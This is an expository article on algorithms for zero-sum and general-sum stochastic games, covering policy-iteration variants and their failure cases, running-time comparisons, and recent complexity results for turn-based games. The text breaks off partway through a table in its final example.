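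The usual name is slightly misleading. Akian, Cochet-Terrasson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* that Hoffman and Karp treated long-run average payoffs, and that Eric Denardo proposed the discounted version in 1967. Hoffman and Karp also had to assume that play can get from any state to any other under all stationary policies. The Big Match violates this assumption because it never leaves the state that follows a prediction of 1.

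An algorithm does not have to solve player 2's decision process completely. Van der Wal (1981), in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, studies a family of methods that includes Hoffman–Karp. After solving the stage games, these methods apply Tₓ to the guess m times. The method with m = 1 is value iteration, because TₓV equals TV, and the methods approach Hoffman–Karp as m grows. Each application of Tₓ still requires finding player 2's best action in every state.

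### Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak: evaluate the current pair

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak removed that optimisation in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Geometrical Interpretation* (1969). Their method keeps both players' policies from the stage games:

1. Solve the stage games built from V and keep both optimal policies, x and y.
2. Compute the value of the pair (x, y) by solving one linear equation per state.
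3. Replace V by this value.

In the A/B game, if the initial guess for the value is 0, both players choose each action with probability 1/2. This pair of strategies has a value of 4/7 ≈ 0.5714. In the next pair, both players choose A with probability 9/16, and the value is 260/463, which differs from the true value by about 0.000002. After two rounds of value iteration, the error is still 0.006.

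The algorithm is fast because it applies Newton's method to the equation V = TV. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent, solves the simpler equation, and repeats from the answer. Here, the tangent to T at the current guess V is the one-step update with the players' strategies fixed at x and y. This update agrees with T at V. It also has the same slope there if every stage game has only one solution, because a small change to a matrix then changes its value as if the players kept their strategies. Solving the tangent equation gives the value of the pair (x, y). Close to the solution of a smooth equation, Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits in every round.

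*Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2025) gives operation counts for each step. With S states and A and B actions, where A is at least B, filling in the stage games takes on the order of S²AB operations, solving them to accuracy δ takes S(A+B)^1.5 A² log(1/δ), and evaluating a pair of policies takes S³. For 1,000 states, ten actions each and δ = 10⁻⁶, these come to roughly 100 million, 120 million and a billion operations, ignoring constant factors. A round of Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak therefore takes about five times as many operations as a round of value iteration. A round of Hoffman–Karp takes even more. If it solves player 2's decision process by Howard's method, it must solve a linear system of this size for every policy that player 2 tries.

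Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak could prove convergence only under a restrictive condition, which Raghavan's survey reproduces. In each state, the probability of moving to a given next state depends on the joint action. The difference between the largest and smallest values of this probability, summed over all next states, must be at most (1−γ)/γ, which is 0.11 for γ = 0.9. If the players' actions can determine which of two states comes next, the sum is 2, and the condition holds only for γ up to 1/3. The condition is not necessary for convergence, since the A/B game violates it and the method still converges there from an initial guess of 0.

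### A game in which the method cycles

In 1978 van der Wal showed that the method can fail in a game with one state in which anything happens. Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, use the same example. This time the row player minimises and the column player maximises. The discount factor is 3/4, and play stays in the state for certain unless the players choose top-right, in which case it stays with probability 1/3 and otherwise ends. Multiplying these probabilities by γ gives the weight on the future:

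| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −3, weight 3/4 | −6, weight 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | −2, weight 3/4 | −1, weight 3/4 |

For a guess v, each entry of the stage game is the reward plus the weight times v. For example, when v = −12, the top-right entry is −6 − 3 = −9. The row player compares the worst outcome of each row, −9 for the top and −10 for the bottom, and chooses the bottom. The column player then chooses right. If both players repeat these choices forever, the total is −1/(1 − 3/4) = −4, which becomes the next guess. The table shows the results for each guess.

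| Guess | Top-left | Top-right | Bottom-left | Bottom-right | Solution | Value of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −12 | −9 | −11 | −10 | bottom-right | −4 |
| −4 | −6 | −7 | −5 | −4 | top-left | −12 |
| −8 | −9 | −8 | −8 | −7 | top-right | −8 |

The method alternates between −12 and −4 forever, although the value of the game is −8. Value iteration from −12 gives −10, −8.5 and −8.125 and continues toward −8. Hoffman–Karp, with the row player's policy fixed during each evaluation, reaches −8 in two rounds. From −12, it evaluates the bottom row against the column player's best reply and gets −4. From −4, it evaluates the top row, where the column player's best reply is the right column, and gets −8.

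The cycle follows from the shape of the graph of Shapley's operator for this game, which has three straight pieces, with slope 3/4 below −10, 1/4 between −10 and −6, and 3/4 above −6. Newton's method extends the piece containing the current guess to a full line and takes that line's fixed point as the next guess. The middle piece gives −8, but the lower one gives −4 and the upper one gives −12, so the natural first guess of 0 leads to the cycle.

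This can't happen with only one player, because the operator is then a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex, so Newton's method converges from any start. In *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*, Bertsekas (2021) traces the failure to the fact that games mix maximising and minimising, which can make the operator neither convex nor concave. In *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Winnicki and Srikant (2023) locate the same problem in the convergence proof. The Hoffman–Karp argument relies on TVˣ ≥ Vˣ, which holds because Vˣ already assumes the best reply. The value of a pair of policies is not computed against a best reply, so the next update can raise or lower it.

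### Shorter Newton steps

In 1991, Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski proposed taking shorter steps when a full one does not help, a standard remedy for Newton's method. They measured progress by the residual TV − V, the change that one round of value iteration would make. Their algorithm still computes the value of the current pair, but uses it only to set the direction of the step. It starts with the full step and keeps shortening it until the sum of squared residuals falls by at least a set fraction of the decrease predicted from the slope.

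This resolves van der Wal's example. The residual is 2 at −12 and −2 at −4, so the full step between them leaves the squared residual unchanged and the algorithm rejects it. If the algorithm halves rejected steps, it tries −8 next.

Filar and Tolwinski claimed their algorithm always converges, but Badger and colleagues show that it can fail to. The slope of the sum of squares can jump where a player is indifferent between actions, and at such a point there may be no step short enough to pass the test.

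Their counterexample has three states and γ = 0.6, and only player 2, who minimises, has a choice. State 2 pays −1/2 forever and state 3 pays 1/2 forever. In state 1 the reward is −0.707 whatever player 2 does, and player 2 chooses which of the other two states comes next. With a starting guess of zero everywhere, the two choices look equally good. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of state 3. The values of this policy are about 0.043, −1.25 and 1.25. Moving a fraction α of the way towards them makes state 2 look worse for player 1 than state 3, so player 2's best choice switches. The sum of squared residuals becomes

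1 + 0.121α + 1.129α²,

which is above its starting value of 1 for every positive α. The algorithm keeps shortening the step forever.

The original method solves this game. It takes the full step, which reveals that state 2 is better for player 2, and finds the optimal policy in the next round. The counterexample depends on an unlucky tie at the start, but Badger and colleagues construct a similar one for the starting guess that Filar and Tolwinski prescribed. They also suspect that the algorithm could get stuck without starting at a tie, by taking ever smaller steps towards one.

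### Falling back on value iteration

Badger and colleagues propose Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI), which accepts the value of the current pair only if it passes a simpler test. The test uses the largest absolute residual over all states, which value iteration shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round. Leaving aside small errors in solving the stage games, a round works as follows:

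1. Solve the stage games built from V and compute the value U of the resulting pair.
2. If the residual of U is at most γ times that of V, make U the next guess.
3. Otherwise, if up to m rounds of value iteration are certain to bring the residual of U down to this target, apply them until it gets there.
4. If not, discard U and make TV the next guess.

Each round therefore reduces the residual to at most γ times its previous value, which rules out cycles. RCPI needs no more rounds than the worst-case bound for value iteration, though each round takes more computation. The algorithm can stop when 2γ/(1−γ) times the residual is below ε, because policies that are optimal in the stage games then form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

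In van der Wal's example with m = 0, the proposed move from −12 to −4 fails the test because the absolute residual stays at 2. The algorithm falls back to −10 and then reaches −8 in one or two more rounds, depending on how it breaks a tie.

### Lookahead and smoothing

Winnicki and Srikant's algorithm improves the guess before using it to choose policies. It applies Shapley's operator H − 1 times, solves the stage games once more to obtain a pair of policies, and then simulates m steps of that pair to update the values. With H = 3 and exact evaluation, it leaves van der Wal's cycle in one round. Two applications of the operator turn −12 into −8.5 and −4 into −7.5. Both results are on the middle piece of the graph, which leads to −8.

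They prove convergence for every discounted zero-sum game if

γ^(H−1) + 2(1 + γᵐ) γ^(H−1)/(1−γ) < 1.

This requires a lot of lookahead, with H at least 30 for γ = 0.9 and 529 for γ = 0.99, even when evaluation is exact. The guaranteed convergence is also slow. For γ = 0.9 and H = 30, the theorem ensures that each round reduces the error to about 94% of its previous value, while the 29 rounds of value iteration inside it would reduce the error to 5% on their own. The theorem proves that the method converges but gives no reason to prefer it to value iteration. The method can only have an advantage in games where much less lookahead is enough.

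Bertsekas proposes another method, in which the players' choices alternate and a modified evaluation step remains a contraction whatever the current policies are. Different processors can then update different states without waiting for each other. Winnicki and Srikant note that this method needs more storage than the original.

Ren and colleagues start from Hoffman–Karp and try to make the best reply cheaper to compute. If the column player maximises and reply b is worth q(b), they replace the maximum of q by

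(1/ρ) log Σ y(b) exp(ρ q(b)),

where y is the column player's current policy and ρ is a positive number. For ρ near zero this is close to the average of q under y, as in Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak. For large ρ it approaches the maximum over all replies that y uses. In van der Wal's game, a row player who mixes equally can hold the column player to −7. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55 on the two columns, the formula gives −7.62 for ρ = 1 and −7.06 for ρ = 20.

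The approximation fails if y gives the best reply no weight. From a guess of −4, the solution of the stage game puts all the weight on the left column, and the smoothed evaluation is −12. From −12, all the weight moves to the right column, and the evaluation is −4. The smoothed method therefore repeats van der Wal's cycle for every ρ. Ren and colleagues miss this case in their convergence argument because their error bound uses the largest weight in y instead of the weight of the best reply. Giving all replies equal weight corrects the bound and reduces accuracy only slightly. For ρ = 10, the estimate in the example changes from −7.12 to −7.14.

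### Running times

Badger and colleagues timed these methods on randomly generated games. In every state, each player had 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 actions. The small games had 20 to 100 states and discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99, and the large ones had 200 to 1,000 states and discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. They also tested robust decision problems, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within given limits, including a group of inventory management problems with up to 200 states. The table gives median times in seconds. A dash means they did not run the method on the large problems because it was too slow.

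| Method | Small games | Large games | Small inventory | Large inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 | 2.4 | 23,629.6 |
| Hoffman–Karp | 0.5 | – | 0.4 | – |
| Hoffman–Karp, approximate replies | 0.6 | – | 0.4 | – |
| Lookahead | 1.0 | – | 0.8 | – |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 87.2 |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 86.9 |
| RCPI, m = 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 87.8 |
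| RCPI, m unlimited | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 84.8 |

The four methods that evaluate a pair of policies with a single linear system are about equally fast. On the large games, they were about 110 times faster than value iteration. On the large inventory problems, where solving the stage games takes a lot of computation, value iteration took more than six and a half hours and the others took about a minute and a half.

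The advantage depends on the problem. In a gambling problem where a reward arrives only at the end of a long sequence of bets, RCPI was only about twice as fast as value iteration on the large instances, and Hoffman–Karp was slower than value iteration on the small ones. Exact evaluation is mostly wasted effort until information about the reward has spread back through the states.

Michèle Breton had found a similar ranking in her doctoral thesis, where she tested the methods on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per player. Raghavan reports that Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak was the fastest method whenever it converged. Hoffman–Karp was better than value iteration at approximating the values but worse at finding near-optimal strategies.

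A method may have an excellent median time even if it fails on a few problems by cycling. In the large inventory tests, Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak stopped making progress after about 100 seconds and cycled between wrong values, while RCPI continued to converge.

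## Turn-based zero-sum games

Chess and backgammon are turn-based games, and so are many problems in program verification, where a controller must meet a specification whatever its environment does. Because only one player moves in each state, neither player needs to randomise, and the irrational values that make simultaneous-move games hard to solve exactly do not arise. Even so, solving these games in polynomial time when γ is part of the input was an open problem for more than thirty years, until a series of results in the autumn of 2026.

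### Why deterministic policies are enough

If only player 1 chooses in state s, the stage game at s is a matrix with a single column. Its value is the largest entry, and player 1 gets it by picking that row with certainty. In player 2's states the matrix has a single row, and the value is the smallest entry. Shapley's operator therefore becomes

TV(s) = max or min over actions a of r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

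with the maximum in player 1's states and the minimum in player 2's. Optimal play in the stage games built from V\* is optimal in the whole game, so each player has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic. If the rewards, the probabilities and γ are fractions, so are the values of any such pair of policies, and they have only polynomially many digits.

Deterministic policies also suffice when player 1 maximises the long-run average reward, unlike in the Big Match. There are finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, and whether a given pair is optimal at discount factor γ depends on the signs of finitely many rational functions of γ, each of which changes sign finitely often. Some pair is therefore optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The policies in such a pair are called Blackwell optimal, and they are also optimal for the average reward. *Thresholds for Sensitive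 Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* studies how close to 1 γ must be for every discounted-optimal policy to be Blackwell optimal.

### Short proofs for both answers

In 1992, Anne Condon studied a simplified version of these games, called simple stochastic games. Each state belongs to player 1, to player 2 or to chance, and player 1 wins if play reaches a target state. There are no other rewards and no discounting.

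In a small example, player 1 can stop, which wins with probability 0.3, or pass. After a pass, player 2 can stop, in which case player 1 wins with probability 0.7, or toss a fair coin. Heads wins for player 1, and tails returns the move to player 1. The value of this game is 0.7. Player 1 guarantees it by always passing, because if player 2 keeps tossing the coin, it will eventually land heads. Player 2 holds player 1 to 0.7 by always stopping.

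Suppose we want to decide whether the value is at least some number c. An optimal policy for player 1 proves a "yes" answer, and an optimal policy for player 2 proves a "no" answer. Once either policy is fixed, the other player faces a Markov decision process, which linear programming solves in polynomial time, so we can check what the policy guarantees. Condon's problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, the corresponding class for "no" answers. It can't be NP-complete unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

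This argument depends on deterministic policies, which take few digits to write down, so it does not carry over to simultaneous moves.

### Three problems that are one

In 2009 Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen showed that solving simple stochastic games, discounted turn-based games and turn-based mean-payoff games are equivalent problems. In a mean-payoff game, player 1 maximises the long-run average reward. Each problem reduces to the next in a cycle, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of the three gives one for the others, provided that the algorithm handles numbers written in binary, including γ.

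To turn a discounted game into a simple stochastic game, first scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After action a in state s, let play continue as before with probability γ, end in a win for player 1 with probability (1−γ)r(s, a), and end in a loss otherwise. The winning probability w then satisfies

w(s) = max or min over a of (1−γ)r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′),

which is the equation for the discounted values multiplied by 1−γ.

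Turning a simple stochastic game into a mean-payoff game is easier. Once play reaches the target, it stays there forever and the reward is 1 at every step. The reward in all other states is 0. The long-run average reward is then 1 if player 1 reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

The last translation, from mean-payoff back to discounted games, replaces the average reward with a discounted sum whose discount factor is very close to 1. Suppose a game has no chance, n states and whole-number rewards between −W and W. Under deterministic policies, play ends up repeating a cycle of at most n states. The average reward over this cycle is a fraction with a denominator of at most n, so two different averages are at least 1/(n(n−1)) apart. For any pair of policies, the discounted value times 1−γ is within 2n(1−γ)W of the average. Setting γ = 1 − 1/(4n³W) makes this error at most 1/(2n²), which is less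 than half the gap between averages, so optimal policies for the discounted game are also optimal for the average. With 100 states and rewards up to 1,000, this γ is 0.99999999975, which has only eleven decimals but gives an effective horizon of four billion steps.

For games without chance, Zwick and Paterson's *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* gave an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n and W. It runs undiscounted backward induction for 4n³W steps, divides the result by the number of steps and rounds to the only nearby fraction that could be the game's value. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial. It is fast for small rewards, but each extra digit in W multiplies the time by ten. Chance can make the effective horizon much longer. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reports that Boros and others showed that γ may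 have to be exponentially close to 1 even with one player and a single random state.

Parity games, which are central to program verification, can be converted into mean-payoff games. Each state in a parity game has a whole number called its priority, and player 1 wins an infinite play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. The conversion gives each state with priority p a reward of (−n)^p, where n is the number of states. On any cycle, the reward for the highest priority outweighs all the smaller ones combined, so the average reward is positive exactly when that priority is even. With ten states and priorities up to 5, the rewards reach 100,000 in size, which makes pseudo-polynomial methods impractical for larger games.

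### Strategy iteration with a fixed discount factor

Strategy iteration is the Hoffman–Karp scheme with deterministic policies. Each round computes Vˣ, the payoff that player 1's policy x guarantees, and then switches to the best action given Vˣ in each state where player 1 moves.

In the stop-or-pass game, suppose player 1's initial strategy is to stop, for a payoff of 0.3. Player 2's best reply is to pass, because the coin toss then gives player 1 an expected 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, less than the 0.7 player 1 would get if player 2 stopped. Player 2's state is therefore worth 0.65, so player 1 switches to passing. Player 2's best reply is now to stop, which makes both states worth 0.7, and neither player can gain by switching.

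In 2010 Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved that the number of rounds is at most proportional to

(m/(1−γ)) · log(n/(1−γ)),

where n is the number of states and m the total number of actions. The digits in the rewards and probabilities do not appear in this bound. For any fixed γ, this gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for discounted turn-based games. The proof extends work by Yinyu Ye on decision processes with a single player.

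The idea is that every so often, the method discards an action for good. Define the loss of action a in one of player 1's states s as

ℓ(s, a) = V\*(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′).

This is what player 1 gives up by taking a once and playing optimally afterwards, so an optimal action has a loss of zero. Two facts connect the losses to the shortfall V\* − Vˣ of a policy x:

- If x uses action a in state s, its shortfall at s is at least ℓ(s, a), because player 2 can reply with an optimal policy and player 1 incurs the loss at the first step.
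- If no action of x has a loss above d, the shortfall is at most d/(1−γ) everywhere, since player 1 gives up at most d per step.

Let d be the largest loss among the actions of the current policy, and suppose action a in state s has this loss. Each round multiplies the shortfall by at most γ, so after k more rounds it is at most γᵏd/(1−γ). Once this bound is less than d, no later policy can use a in s, because using it would make the shortfall at least d. This takes 22 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 459 for γ = 0.99.

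If player 1 has 100 states with three actions each, the method can discard at most 200 actions before a single policy remains. With γ = 0.9, it therefore takes at most 4,400 rounds, regardless of how many digits the rewards have. This version of the argument uses the shortfall at the worst state, so the logarithm no longer depends on n.

### Discount factors close to 1

For γ = 0.999999, the same argument guarantees only that one action is discarded every 13.8 million rounds. If γ is part of the input, each additional 9 at the end of γ multiplies this number by more than ten, so the bound is exponential in the number of digits of γ.

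In 2009 Oliver Friedmann constructed parity games on which strategy iteration really is this slow, because it behaves like a binary counter. Groups of states act as bits, and each policy improvement raises the counter by only a small amount. A counter with 50 bits passes through about a million billion settings. When these games are translated into discounted games, the discount factors are extremely close to 1. John Fearnley soon found similar examples among one-player games, which linear programming could already solve in polynomial time.

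Small changes can destroy the carefully arranged structure of such games. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) makes this precise for games without chance, using smoothed analysis, which measures running time after small random changes to the input. This is consistent with policy iteration's good performance in practice, but a modeller who needs the exact answer for a particular game can't change its rewards.

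### Subexponential randomised algorithms

Strategy iteration switches actions in all states at once. Walter Ludwig showed in 1995 that choosing switches at random gives a better guarantee. For simplicity, suppose player 1 has n states with two actions each. Starting from some policy, Ludwig's method works recursively:

1. Pick one of the n states at random and keep its current action fixed.
2. Solve the remaining game, which has n−1 free states, by the same method.
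3. If the other action in the chosen state would now be an improvement, switch to it and solve the game again from the new policy.

The gain comes from the last step. For each state, imagine the best policy that keeps the current action there, and rank the states by the total value of that policy. If the chosen state is ranked ith from the bottom, the switch produces a policy better than anything possible with the old action in that state or in any of the i−1 states below it. The old actions in all of these states can never return, so only n−i choices remain. A random pick is equally likely to have any rank, which gives the following bound on the expected number of switches f(n):

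f(n) = f(n−1) + (1/n) · [ (1 + f(0)) + (1 + f(1)) + … + (1 + f(n−1)) ].

This bound grows roughly like e^(2√n), which is called subexponential. For 100 states, the bound is about 28 million switches, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ policies. It does not depend on γ, the rewards or the probabilities.

Halman, in *Strongly subexponential algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games, Parity Games, Mean Payoff Games*, obtained subexponential bounds for states with more than two actions by showing that the games are LP-type problems, a wider family of optimisation problems for which a similar random recursion was already known. Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, tightened the bound for a method that removes one random action at a time instead of fixing a whole state. The paper covers discounted and undiscounted stochastic games and mean-payoff games.

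The first deterministic algorithm with a subexponential bound also came in 2026. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) credits it to Feodorov and Haslebacher, who treated the values as the fixed point of a contraction and ignored the players' policies. They looked for a faster way to find the fixed point than applying the map repeatedly.

### Quasipolynomial time

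In 2017 Cristian Calude and others solved parity games in quasipolynomial time, meaning 2^((log L)^c) for an input of length L and a constant c. No quasipolynomial algorithm was known for mean-payoff or simple stochastic games until the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI released proofs by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among these results a family of quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games.

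The preprint of October 5 covers turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games with whole-number rewards and rational probabilities, all written in binary. As Lu and colleagues report, its deterministic algorithm finds the states whose value is at least zero in

2^(O((log(L+2))²))

operations on single bits. Subtracting a number c from all rewards lowers every value by c, so the algorithm can also test any other threshold, and repeated tests determine the values. Leaving out the constants, its bound is L^(log₂ L), which drops below 2^(√L) only for inputs longer than 65,536 bits.

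The same month, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, obtained a similar bound by a different route. OpenAI's algorithms use the monotonicity of the value operator. Soleymani and Farina's needs only the contraction property, so it also approximates the values of games with simultaneous moves. With d states, it takes at most

( log(1/((1−γ)ε)) )^(C log² d)

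arithmetic operations and evaluations of the operator to come within ε of the fixed point, where C is a constant and the values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The algorithm keeps an interval for each state that contains the state's value under V\*. In every round, it moves one end of each interval inward by an eighth of the interval's length. About 104 rounds reduce the lengths from 1 to one millionth, regardless of γ. The difficult part is choosing which end to move. Moving an end is wrong only if the state's value lies within the eighth that is removed, so the algorithm needs to choose reliably only when the value is close to one of the ends.

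To get it, Soleymani and Farina split the states into two halves according to the side lengths of the current box. They solve each half recursively while holding the values of the other half fixed at the centre of the box. The result is reliable only if V\* is extremely close to an end. Repeating the procedure on many altered boxes and taking a majority vote makes it reliable over the whole eighth. This is boosting, a machine learning technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one.

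### Strongly polynomial linear programming

On November 24, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Whether one existed had been a famous open problem since 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations in Khachiyan's method grows with the number of digits in the input, even when the numbers of variables and constraints are fixed.

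For games with one player, the consequence is immediate. The optimal values of a discounted Markov decision process solve the linear program

minimise Σ V(s)
subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

The new algorithm therefore solves every discounted decision process in a number of operations that depends only on the numbers of states and actions, whereas Ye's bound required a fixed γ. It also applies to strategy iteration, where computing player 2's best reply means solving a discounted decision process, but it does not change the number of rounds.

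This linear program does not work with two players. In player 2's states, V(s) must equal the smallest of the expressions on the right, so the constraints there would have to be upper bounds, and minimising the sum would push the values below those bounds. A search procedure in OpenAI's proof does help with games, and Lu and colleagues adapt it to find fixed points.

### From a fixed-point search to polynomial time

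The search relies on a property of contractions: applying the operator always moves the value in the right direction in the state where the guess is furthest from the truth. If the largest error is D, the new guess is off by at most γD in every state, so the value in that state must have moved closer. For example, let γ = 0.9, and suppose that state 2 gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while state 1 gives no reward and leads to state 2. The true values of states 1 and 2 are 9 and 10. Applying the operator once to the guess (8, 5) gives (4.5, 5.5). State 2's value, which had the larger error, moves toward the truth, while state 1's moves away from it.

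But an algorithm doesn't know which state this is. OpenAI's procedure, extremal-price search, handles this with an enormous collection of "experts", each a guess at where the solution lies in up to five coordinates. It gives each expert a weight, uses the weights to choose the next point to test, and then adjusts them according to how well each guess fits the directions observed. The total weight never grows. If the search failed, the experts with correct guesses would have to hold more weight than the total, which is impossible. Experts that have behaved identically share one record, which keeps the computation manageable.

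Lu and colleagues use this to prove that, for any map of a d-dimensional cube into itself that never increases the largest coordinate difference between two points, a point that the map moves by at most 2^(−q) can be found in time polynomial in d and q. Soleymani and Farina had already pointed out in October that a polynomial-time method of this kind would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games. For a discounted turn-based game, the full solution takes four steps:

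1. Multiply the rewards by 1−γ and scale them so that all values lie between −1 and 1.
2. Find a V that Shapley's operator changes by at most η in any state. This V is within η/(1−γ) of V\*.
3. In each state, choose the best action according to V.
4. Solve the linear equations for this pair of policies.

Step 2 remains practical for long horizons because adding another 9 to γ (say, going from 0.99 to 0.999) requires only one more decimal place in η, whereas value iteration would need about ten times as many rounds. Step 3 gives exactly optimal policies if η is small enough. The loss of an action is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have polynomially many digits, so any nonzero loss is at least some known positive bound, and an accurate enough V distinguishes optimal actions from the others. Step 4 then gives the exact values.

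Discounted turn-based games with γ given in binary thus have a polynomial-time algorithm that returns exact values and deterministic optimal policies. Andersson and Miltersen's translations extend this to simple stochastic and mean-payoff games, and therefore to parity games. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in perfect-information stochastic zero-sum games among the results of that November.

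The same search can approximate the discounted values of simultaneous-move games in time polynomial in the numbers of digits of γ and of the accuracy, because Shapley's operator is a contraction there too and can be evaluated by linear programming. This result supersedes the PPAD and UEOPL bounds on the approximation problem. Sums of square roots are still an obstacle to computing exact solutions. The time bound is also not polynomial in B for discount factors such as Asadi and Chatterjee's 1 − 2^(−2^B), which have exponentially many digits in B.

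These results mainly show that an algorithm exists. The proven bound on the number of tests in the search grows with the 60th power of the number of states, reaching 10⁶⁰ for ten states, and policy iteration remains the practical choice.

Knowing the values of a mean-payoff game may not help much in finding optimal policies. Suppose in state A, player 1 can stay and earn 1, or earn 1 while moving to state B, where the only move leads back to A and costs 1. Both states have value 1, so comparing the values of the next states does not separate the two actions, yet always moving to B earns an average of 0. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that, in general, finding optimal policies from the values is as hard as solving the game from scratch. Reducing the game to a discounted game avoids this problem, because in a discounted game the best action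 given the exact values is always optimal.

### Few random states

The four-step algorithm is polynomial but not strongly polynomial, because the accuracy it needs depends on the digits of the input. Lu and colleagues obtain a strongly polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games with a fixed number k of random states. If N is 2 plus the number of states and possible moves, it takes

N^(O(2^k))

operations and returns exact values and deterministic optimal policies. The rewards and probabilities can be any real numbers, provided that the algorithm can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare them exactly.

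It starts with discounted games without chance. The algorithm keeps a policy for each player. Player 1's policy guarantees player 1 at least L, and player 2's policy holds player 1 to at most U. In each round, the algorithm solves an auxiliary fixed-point problem around the midpoint of L and U and changes an action only where this improves the guarantee. Each round at least halves the largest gap between U and L.

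Halving the gap alone would take more rounds when the input numbers have more digits. But without chance, play follows a path and then repeats a cycle, so every possible gap is a combination of terms from a limited list. Lu and colleagues show that all possible gaps lie in polynomially many ranges of moderate width. A game with rewards of 1 and 10¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, may have gaps of either order of magnitude and none in a wide stretch between them. The algorithm crosses that stretch in a single round, so the number of rounds before the gap reaches zero depends on neither the rewards nor γ.

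The algorithm then removes random states one at a time. It replaces a random state with an end state whose payoff X is unknown, and runs the solver for the simpler game with X as a symbol. Whenever the solver must compare two quantities, the answer depends on whether the true X is above or below some number y. To determine this, the algorithm sets the payoff to y, solves the simpler game, and computes the random state's value from the values of its successors. If this value is more than y, the true X is above y, and if it is less, the true X is below y.

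Each comparison may require solving a game with one fewer random state. Each additional random state therefore roughly squares the running time, which doubles the exponent. Finally, the algorithm chooses a discount factor close enough to 1 that optimal policies for the discounted game are also optimal for the average payoff.

With k = 0, this gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games without chance, whereas the running time of Zwick and Paterson's algorithm grows in proportion to the rewards. With five random states, the exponent is about 32 times as large as with none. For simple stochastic games whose random states are fair coin tosses, a 2012 algorithm by Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen has a much better bound, proportional to k2^k(k log k + n). For a game with 1,000 states, ten of them coin tosses, this expression is about ten million.

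## General-sum games with known rules

Turn-based zero-sum games can be solved in polynomial time, but finding a stationary equilibrium of a two-player general-sum turn-based game is PPAD-complete, even with two actions per state and a discount factor of 1/2. Value iteration also fails, because a general-sum stage game has no single value to use in the next iteration.

### Why value iteration fails

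Suppose that in some stage game two players each choose A or B and get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose A, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, these payoffs are swapped. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. In a third equilibrium, player 1 chooses A with probability 3/4, player 2 chooses A with probability 1/4, and each has an expected payoff of 3/4. The new guess for player 1's value could therefore be 3, 1 or 3/4.

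A fixed rule, such as always taking the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, makes the update single-valued but not continuous. For example, if we add t to both players' payoffs for A–A and subtract it from both payoffs for B–B, the rule picks A–A when t is slightly above zero, giving player 1 about 3, and B–B when t is slightly below zero, giving player 1 about 1. A change of one millionth in the old guess can therefore change the new guess by about 2, but Shapley's contraction argument requires the update to shrink changes.

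Any other rule must also jump from one equilibrium to another somewhere as t rises from −2 to 2. For t below −1 the only equilibrium is B–B, and for t above 1 it is A–A. In between, all three equilibria exist and their payoffs never coincide.

### A game whose only stationary equilibrium is mixed

Value iteration can fail even in turn-based games, where the stage games are trivial. Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman showed this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005) using a two-state game with discount factor γ = 3/4. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2, and the choice is between "keep", which stays in the current state, and "send", which moves to the other one.

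| State | Action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1 chooses) | keep | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (player 1 chooses) | send | 0 | 3 |
| 2 (player 2 chooses) | keep | 3 | 1 |
| 2 (player 2 chooses) | send | 0 | 0 |

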